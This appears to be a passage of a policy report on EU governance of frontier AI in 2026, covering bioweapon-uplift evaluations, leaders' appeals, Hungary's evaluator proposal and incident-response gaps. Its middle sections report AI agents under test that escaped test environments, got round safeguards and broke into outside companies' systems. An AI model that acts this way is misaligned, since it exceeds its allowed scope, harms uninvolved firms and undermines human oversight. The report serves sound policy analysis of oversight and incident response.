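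By June 2026 Anthropic's language was stronger. In the system card reporting its pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

These statements are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues studied beginners using older models, while Anthropic was describing capable groups using a much newer model without the safeguards in the version customers get. If both are right, the danger in 2026 came less from lone amateurs than from teams that already had money and some expertise. Countering those teams would be more a job for intelligence and counter-terrorism services than for the police officers who train for incidents in stadiums.

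A developer makes a precautionary classification when it cannot rule out a danger, and it then applies safeguards as though the danger were real. That is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the model has helped anybody come closer to a weapon. An attacker with a good answer from a model would still need materials, practical skill and time, and would risk being noticed. The trial showed how much the practical part can matter. Developers also have mixed motives, because an alarming assessment can make a product look powerful, while a reassuring one makes it easier to sell.

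Demanding proof of harm before acting is the opposite mistake. Regulators can learn from the first accidents with most products, but the first accident with an engineered pathogen might be an epidemic, so a precautionary rule makes more sense there than almost anywhere else. A government can instead reasonably ask that somebody other than the developer repeat the tests, which is the job of the external evaluators that the Code requires.

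### Why health and civil-protection ministries stayed at the edge

Health ministries and civil protection authorities took part in the EU's CBRN work. There is little sign that either became involved in supervising AI models, although the preparedness strategy had asked them to work together.

The most obvious reason is the lack of a triggering event. Mythos had drawn finance ministers' attention to hacking within a month, but nothing similar happened in biology. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced attackers was one finding in a long technical document, and three days later the American ban on foreign users dominated the news. Health ministries had experienced their own shock in the Covid-19 pandemic, but it taught them to buy vaccines jointly and keep reserves. When AI arrived, they already had a programme for biological danger and could treat the new threat as part of it.

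The public evidence was also harder to use. Anthropic could describe software flaws publicly once the maintainers had repaired them, but a biologist who finds that a model gives dangerously good advice can't publish the advice. Ministers therefore have a developer's summary and a null result, and a cautious official can rely on either. Thin evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because finance ministers acted on Mythos when nobody in the EU had tried it. Their banks wanted the model and could not get it, whereas no obvious group of voters or companies was asking a health minister for help with a biological equivalent.

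Responsibility for the subject is also scattered. Within the Commission, the health department handles countermeasures, the civil protection department runs rescEU, and the home affairs department covers counter-terrorism. The AI Office is responsible for AI models. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, works on the treaties, and its *EU recaps its action against the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* covers nuclear non-proliferation and the fight against the return of chemical weapons. Member states remain, in the Commission's words, "the primary actors" in civil protection and crisis response. The Commission has itself complained that both the EU's crisis tools and the rules on biological misuse are fragmented.

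Responsibility for cybersecurity is also divided among many agencies, supervisors and national centres, so division does not by itself stop a government from acting. But ENISA could take on the work as soon as ministers became interested, and no EU agency has a comparable role for biological misuse. A health minister worried by the Mythos 5 system card would have had to persuade the colleague responsible for digital policy, or write to the AI Office, which had no formal link to the health authorities.

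The proposed Advisory Group would provide part of that link if Parliament and the Council keep it in the Biotech Act. The Commission could act sooner, without a new law, by making biology compulsory in its call for the 2027 evaluation capacity, as it has already done for cybersecurity.

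## September to December 2026: agents out of control and the demand for an incident plan

The July action plan dealt with people who use AI models to attack others. That summer, developers found that models they were testing had broken into companies that were not part of the test. Loss of control had mostly been left out of the security argument, but it now became central to the debate. Heads of government called for independent testing and shared incident reports, and three governments wanted the EU to prepare for serious AI incidents. EU leaders discussed AI in November and postponed the rest of the discussion until February 2027.

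### Break-ins without a criminal

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. By the end of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that agents under test had broken into real outside systems. In OpenAI's case, the victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

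It is debatable how far each case was a loss of control. Gemini guessed login details that it took to be within the scope of the test, which suggests a badly marked boundary as much as a model resisting control. The difference hardly matters to the company whose systems the model entered, but it matters for policy. Better test procedures would fix a badly marked boundary, but they might not be enough for a model that deliberately gets round its safeguards.

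The incidents exposed a weakness in the EU's plans. The July action plan relied on structured access, which controls who may use a model. Neither structured access nor filters on what customers may ask would have prevented any of these break-ins, because no outside user was involved. The break-ins also happened during testing, whereas the Code of Practice requires a full report to the AI Office only when a model goes on sale.

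They also made loss of control easier for governments to grasp, because every government has officials who deal with break-ins. Until then, no ministry had been obviously responsible for loss of control.

### Von der Leyen backs a slower pace

In August, after the first hacking incidents, Virkkunen still described the danger as misuse. She said the AI Act provides safeguards against hostile actors who want to exploit the technology, according to MLex's *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*.

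Von der Leyen went further on 16 September, in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She too started with misuse, saying that new models would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them, as quoted in Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She then named a second danger, self-improving models, which help to build more capable versions of themselves. She treated the cases of agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code as an early sign of worse to come, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

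Von der Leyen's main evidence was what the developers were saying. A few days earlier, Amodei had called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported him. She told the members that politicians should speak about the danger as plainly as the developers did. Her argument is reasonable, since companies rarely ask for limits on their own business, but an agreed pace for everyone would also suit the companies already in the lead.

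She promised to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down. She also promised joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of quotes and initiatives, introduces this joint work with the words "Continue working", so it was at least partly existing policy. The Commission scheduled new initiatives on industrial AI in five sectors, including defence and space, for November, but set no date for the meeting with the developers.

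Von der Leyen seemed to pull back from the July action plan's position on European models. The Commission had argued in the plan that not building them might cost more than building them, but she now said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to gain the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, called this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was considered essential to Europe's independence. Von der Leyen still wanted Europe to have its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, and more computing power, but gave no figures.

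In another part of the speech she proposed a security protocol modelled on NATO's Article 4, which lets any ally call an emergency meeting. She wanted it for incidents that "fall below armed aggression but threaten national security", according to Hindustan Times' *EU chief von der Leyen flags AI, climate, dependency risks*. Her example was an attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport, which she blamed on Russia. An AI agent loose in a power company's network could also fit that description, at least until someone worked out whose it was. But the proposal was about hostile states, and the newspaper does not connect it with her warnings about AI.

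Parliament's reception of von der Leyen's speech was mixed. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers work outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Az EU csak álmodik az MI-fékezésről von der Leyen ígérete ellenére* (2026). The speech also put her at odds with President Trump, who had dismissed the alarm about AI safety. Most of the developers she wanted to invite are American, so any slowdown would depend partly on his government.

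### President Stubb's call

Five days later, on 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include von der Leyen and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, among them Norway, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They cited AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The appeal does not mention criminals, terrorists or hostile states, which had been the core of the security argument until then.

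The signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
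3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The EU's Code of Practice already covers much of the first demand, since it requires external evaluation with some exceptions. A European leader who signed was therefore asking other countries to adopt something close to EU rules, which would change little at home. The second demand would require more of the EU, because companies send their incident reports to the AI Office and there is no routine for sharing them with governments outside the Union.

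Eight of the 27 member states signed: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Denmark and Germany had both asked in 2025 to delay parts of the AI Act. They had focused on the high-risk rules, while the appeal concerns frontier models, so signing it did not contradict their earlier position. Their signatures suggest that a government can find the AI Act burdensome and still want the most capable models tested.

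France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Poland and Sweden were not on the list, nor were the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so absence in September did not mean refusal. Hungary made stronger demands of its own a few weeks later.

### "Well equipped"

In October, Virkkunen claimed that the EU was "well equipped". That claim has a solid legal basis, because the Commission had held its enforcement powers since August and had already sent its first information requests.

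Soares reported that legal experts questioned how far those powers extend when a model causes harm during testing. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". His criticism covered safeguards in general, including those of the developers, whose staff he said felt powerless over the pace of change.

The claim is weaker on staff. In a written reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit's headcount is only slightly above the number Pour Demain and its allies had complained about in April, and far below that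 of Britain's AI Security Institute. Forty specialists can examine a few models thoroughly, but they could hardly do that while also reading the companies' answers to the information requests and handling an emergency.

### Hungary's non-paper

Also in October, Hungary circulated a non-paper with the most far-reaching proposals of any member state. Politico saw the document, and the Greek business site ot.gr carried its report. Hungary wanted a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators, selected in advance and with security clearance, who could act before an incident happened.

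The Hungarian minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, explained the second idea to the news agency MTI on 1 December, in an interview that Bede (2026) published on the Hungarian site 444. EU experts would form a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) and join a company's work on a model during development and testing. They would assess the risks and intervene if necessary, and could slow or stop the development of a model they judged too risky.

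No EU body has such a power today, because the Commission's measures under the AI Act concern the European market. They would come too late if a model due to go on sale in the autumn escaped from its developer's test environment in the spring. Hungary's proposal is aimed at this period before release, and it fits the summer's incidents better than anything in the July action plan.

Nearly all the laboratories the evaluators would inspect are in the United States. The EU can make access to its market conditional on letting evaluators in, and a company with large European sales might agree. But the American government, which cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models in June, could presumably keep European inspectors out as well. Washington might more readily accept evaluators with security clearance. But EU member states grant clearances themselves, so their security services would have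 to vet the evaluators and could influence who joined the team.

Staffing would also be a problem, because the AI Office already has few specialists and an evaluator who spends months in a laboratory can't do other work. Hungary would answer that the team draws on experts from across the EU. This would help if governments released their experts, but they have few to spare.

The proposal also gave the EU a way to respond to the developers' promises. Amodei had suggested bringing independent outside experts into development and testing. Tanács pointed out that this was similar to the proposal, but objected that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough and that governments have to take them over. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, for instance when the evaluators want to delay a profitable model.

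### Finland and Estonia ask for an incident plan

Before the leaders' meeting in Dublin, Finland and Estonia made a more modest request in a letter, which Politico reported on 12 November. They asked for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents. They also wanted Europe to have an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and the risks to safety and security, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, a Romanian version of the report.

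The same letter called for investment in European frontier models, both as an economic priority and as a foundation for Europe's influence over the future of AI. The two governments believed that the EU could still compete at the frontier if it mobilised capital and computing power, and that it had to manage the technology responsibly as it did so. Presenting safety and competitiveness as compatible made the letter easier for other governments to support, but it also let them take up the call for investment and leave the rest.

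An example shows the gap that Finland and Estonia wanted to close. Suppose agents under test at an American company break into a Dutch firm that runs software for hospitals. The firm notices the intrusion and reports it to the Dutch cybersecurity authorities, who cannot know that an AI agent is responsible. The developer discovers the escape some days later. Under the Code, it has two to five days, depending on the damage, to send the AI Office a first report, if it accepts that the Code covers a model it has not yet released.

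The Dutch authorities and the AI Office now each have only part of the information. No procedure requires the AI Office to inform the Dutch authorities, or specifies whom they should ask. If the agents have also entered firms in Germany and Spain, EU-CyCLONe, the network for large cyber crises, can coordinate the national authorities, but its members defend networks and cannot order the developer to shut the agents down. The Commission can require measures from the developer, but its ordinary procedures are designed for disputes that last months rather than hours.

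An incident plan would have to settle in advance who calls the developer, who warns other possible victims and who decides that the emergency is over, among other practical points. Hungary's contact points would provide the telephone numbers. Officials could meet at the crisis coordination hub that the Commission had planned for 2027 under its preparedness strategy. This was the first proposal since the summer that civil protection officials would have found familiar, perhaps because it requires no new theory of AI risk.

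A separate plan for AI could cover incidents that do not look like hacking, such as a model helping to cause an outbreak of disease. Adding the AI Office to the EU's existing cyber procedures, as Poland had more or less proposed in February, would be simpler but would leave those incidents out. There is still a reasonable objection to a separate plan, because the victims of the summer's incidents suffered ordinary break-ins, for which the EU already has procedures. A second plan could leave officials arguing about which one applied while the intruder was still in the network.

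### The leaders in Dublin

On 13 November, the EU's heads of state and government held their first meeting devoted entirely to AI, in Dublin. Safety was on the agenda, but European Council president António Costa wrote in his letter of invitation that the main subject would be how to make Europe less dependent on the United States and China for the technology behind AI. This comes from a Politico article of 9 November, available in Armenian as mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026).

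The leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, is also well known for warning that people could lose control of it. Mensch's company, Mistral, sells European models, and he had already spoken to the finance ministers in July. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026), the leaders discussed how to build a European AI industry while making sure that companies develop the technology responsibly.

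Afterwards, von der Leyen spoke mostly about industry. She said that 37% of EU businesses had used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. The EU was mobilising around EUR 30 billion for seven "AI Gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and needed at least EUR 500 billion for technological sovereignty. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission would propose ways to finance this. Costa announced that the leaders would discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, at a meeting in Alden Biesen, Belgium.

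In that account, neither of them announced arrangements for AI incidents. An informal meeting would have been a poor place to settle them, since leaders do not normally adopt formal decisions there, and the Finnish and Estonian request had become public only the day before. Still, the Commission had a proposal to prepare on financing but, as far as was publicly known, none on incidents.

Hungary's government held both positions. On the eve of the meeting, its prime minister, Péter Magyar, said in Dublin that the EU lagged far behind in AI, according to the headline of Teraz.sk's *Magyar v Dubline* (2026). His technology minister meanwhile wanted European experts to be able to halt the development of the most advanced models, which is consistent with Magyar's statement as long as those models are foreign.

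### The Commission's advisers on ethics and science

Three days after Dublin, two of the Commission's advisory groups, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and called safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI.

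They took up much of the security argument. They wanted Europe to reduce its strategic dependence and be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop them. They also recommended continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and learning from failures and near misses, as aviation authorities do. Near misses matter particularly with agents. An agent that probes an outside network and fails to get in has harmed nobody, so a rule that covers only serious incidents might not capture it, even though it may be the best warning regulators will get.

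The advisers placed fundamental rights and democratic accountability next to security, whereas some advocates had drawn a sharper line between security and rights. They also recommended against compromising existing legislation, four months after the Omnibus had postponed part of the AI Act. Unlike von der Leyen, they proposed varying the pace of development with risk. Lower-risk applications could go ahead faster, while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse systems would first need stronger testing and human oversight. A finance or economy ministry could accept that more easily than a general slowdown.

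### The digital ministers on 1 December

Telecoms and digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December under Irish chairmanship. Shortly before, Anthropic's Amodei had published another essay, repeating his call for a slower pace and proposing legislation. The company had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest, two encryption standards meant to protect data against future quantum computers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* describes the flaws as theoretical, so the announcement did not mean that anyone could now read encrypted messages.

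The fullest account of what ministers said on the way in is Politico's, relayed in Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Tanács wanted the EU to speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement. He argued that governments have to act when even one head of a frontier laboratory publishes an essay like Amodei's.

France's Anne Le Hénanff, who a year earlier had called for delaying parts of the AI Act, said that Europe had to play an important role in creating a framework for AI safety. She added that she did not share the view of some regions of the world that AI safety was their business and not Europe's, a remark presumably aimed at Washington. Her change of emphasis is limited, because a framework between governments would mainly bind American and Chinese developers, whereas the high-risk rules she had wanted to postpone bind French companies.

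Estonia's Liisa Pakosta wanted a global understanding of new risks and gave AI-driven propaganda and autonomous weapons as examples. Neither example involves a developer losing control of a general-purpose model, and the AI Act excludes purely military weapons. By then, "AI safety" covered so many dangers that ministers could agree on it while meaning different things.

Others returned to cyber defence. Virkkunen said the encryption news showed that Europe needed extremely strong cybersecurity, and that cybersecurity was only as strong as its weakest link. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's secretary of state, said legislation was not the solution and asked for more investment in cybersecurity and for automatic responses to such threats. In February, Poland had itself proposed a new duty for the AI Office, so he may only have been rejecting additional laws.

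Germany's Karsten Wildberger thought governments should take the developers' calls for a slowdown seriously, but he argued that Europe should not decide on one while it was still trying to catch up with the most advanced models. His chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had signed Stubb's appeal ten weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the appeal is for testing and standards and does not mention a pause. But Wildberger's argument is odd if the worry is an agent that breaks into European networks, because Europe would suffer the damage whether or not it had a comparable model.

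Greece's minister for digital governance and AI, Dimitris Papastergiou, said governments could not let technology companies decide how much risk societies can bear, according to Newsit. He suggested using the computing power of Europe's AI Factories, which are publicly supported supercomputing centres, to help the AI Office check the safeguards of AI systems independently. Testing a large model takes a lot of computing power, and the centres already exist. He also wanted the AI Act applied effectively, without a regulatory burden that fell on European innovation alone.

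These are the requests of seven governments between September and December. A dash means that none was reported.

| Government | Who spoke | Oversight | Incident response | International agreement | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Science and technology minister; non-paper | Evaluators in laboratories, able to stop development | National contact points | Yes, at the EU's initiative | – |
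| France | Minister for AI and digital affairs | – | – | A framework that Europe helps to create | – |
| Estonia | Justice and digital minister; prime minister (Stubb's call); joint letter | Independent evaluation | EU arrangements | A global understanding of new risks | European frontier models |
| Finland | President and prime minister (Stubb's call); joint letter | Independent evaluation | EU arrangements | Explore an international institution | European frontier models |
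| Greece | Digital governance and AI minister | Computing power for the AI Office; effective use of the AI Act | – | – | Faster approval of data centres |
| Poland | Secretary of state for digital affairs | Legislation "not the solution" | Automatic responses to cyberthreats | – | More for cybersecurity |
| Germany | Chancellor (Stubb's call); digital minister | Mandatory testing, in Stubb's call | Shared incident reports, in Stubb's call | Explore an international institution, in Stubb's call | – |

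Most requests for oversight came from governments that had not been the loudest critics of the AI Act. France and Poland had both asked for delays in 2025, and now France preferred an international framework while Poland preferred spending. Germany was the exception, though the request came from its chancellor rather than the minister who would have to carry it out.

### Who did not speak

No interior or defence minister appears in the table. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers signed Stubb's appeal, and the ministers Politico quoted on 1 December were responsible for digital policy or technology. Pakosta came closest, because she is responsible for justice as well as digital affairs, and justice ministers sit in the same Council formation as interior ministers, but she spoke in Brussels as a digital minister.

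Interior and defence ministers do not attend the formation that met on 1 December, so that meeting reveals little about their ministries. Those ministries could also have helped write their governments' positions without saying so in public. Hungary's demand for evaluators with security clearance looks like something a security official might have added. But the summer's incidents were break-ins, which interior ministries and cyber agencies exist to deal with, and an interior minister who wanted the AI Office to do more had an obvious occasion to say so.

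Foreign ministries and heads of government were a new audience for the argument. They had not had much to do with the AI Act, and an agreement between states suits their work. But an agreement would take years to negotiate, and the EU does not need one to send more people to the AI Office.

### Sixteen capitals and a missed deadline

While the leaders prepared for Dublin, many of their governments were more than a year late with a basic duty under the AI Act. The European Commission had written to remind them before the deadline of 2 August 2025. By then, they had to name their national authorities and a single point of contact, report to the Commission on the authorities' funding and staff, and notify it of their rules on penalties.

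In September 2025, only seven of the 27 had done so, and France, Germany, Italy and Belgium were among those that were late, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). By November 2026, 16 governments had still not finished, according to mitk.am's version of the Politico report. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only preliminary decisions. If the two counts are comparable, four more governments finished in those fourteen months.

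The delay is weak evidence that governments were unconcerned about escaped agents, because the national market surveillance bodies do not supervise frontier model developers. The Omnibus had also made appointing these bodies less urgent by postponing most of the high-risk rules they will enforce.

But an incident plan needs someone who can be reached in each capital, and the single point of contact was the closest thing to this that the law already required. Hungary asked for a network of national contact points for AI emergencies while it was on the list of six. According to the law firm CMS, an earlier Hungarian law had made the minister for enterprise development responsible for market surveillance, so the change of government may have reopened that choice. Austria, which had insisted in February on independent national oversight of police AI, had still not chosen its authority under the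 Act nine months later.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking for formal proceedings against the governments that had missed the deadline. He told Politico that governments should stop blaming the EU for losing the AI race if they could not meet their own deadlines. The Commission can start such proceedings, which can lead to fines from the EU's Court of Justice. It would then be acting against governments whose agreement it needed on the money for sovereignty.

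That money was late too. At the end of October, the body in charge of the gigafactories postponed the deadline for companies to express interest for the second time, to give governments time to finish their national budgets and commit their share. Jan Kavalírek, who was involved in the Czech bid for a gigafactory, had wanted to delay the remaining parts of the AI Act by two years when he was Czech deputy minister. He told Politico that it was very important to keep to the original timetable.
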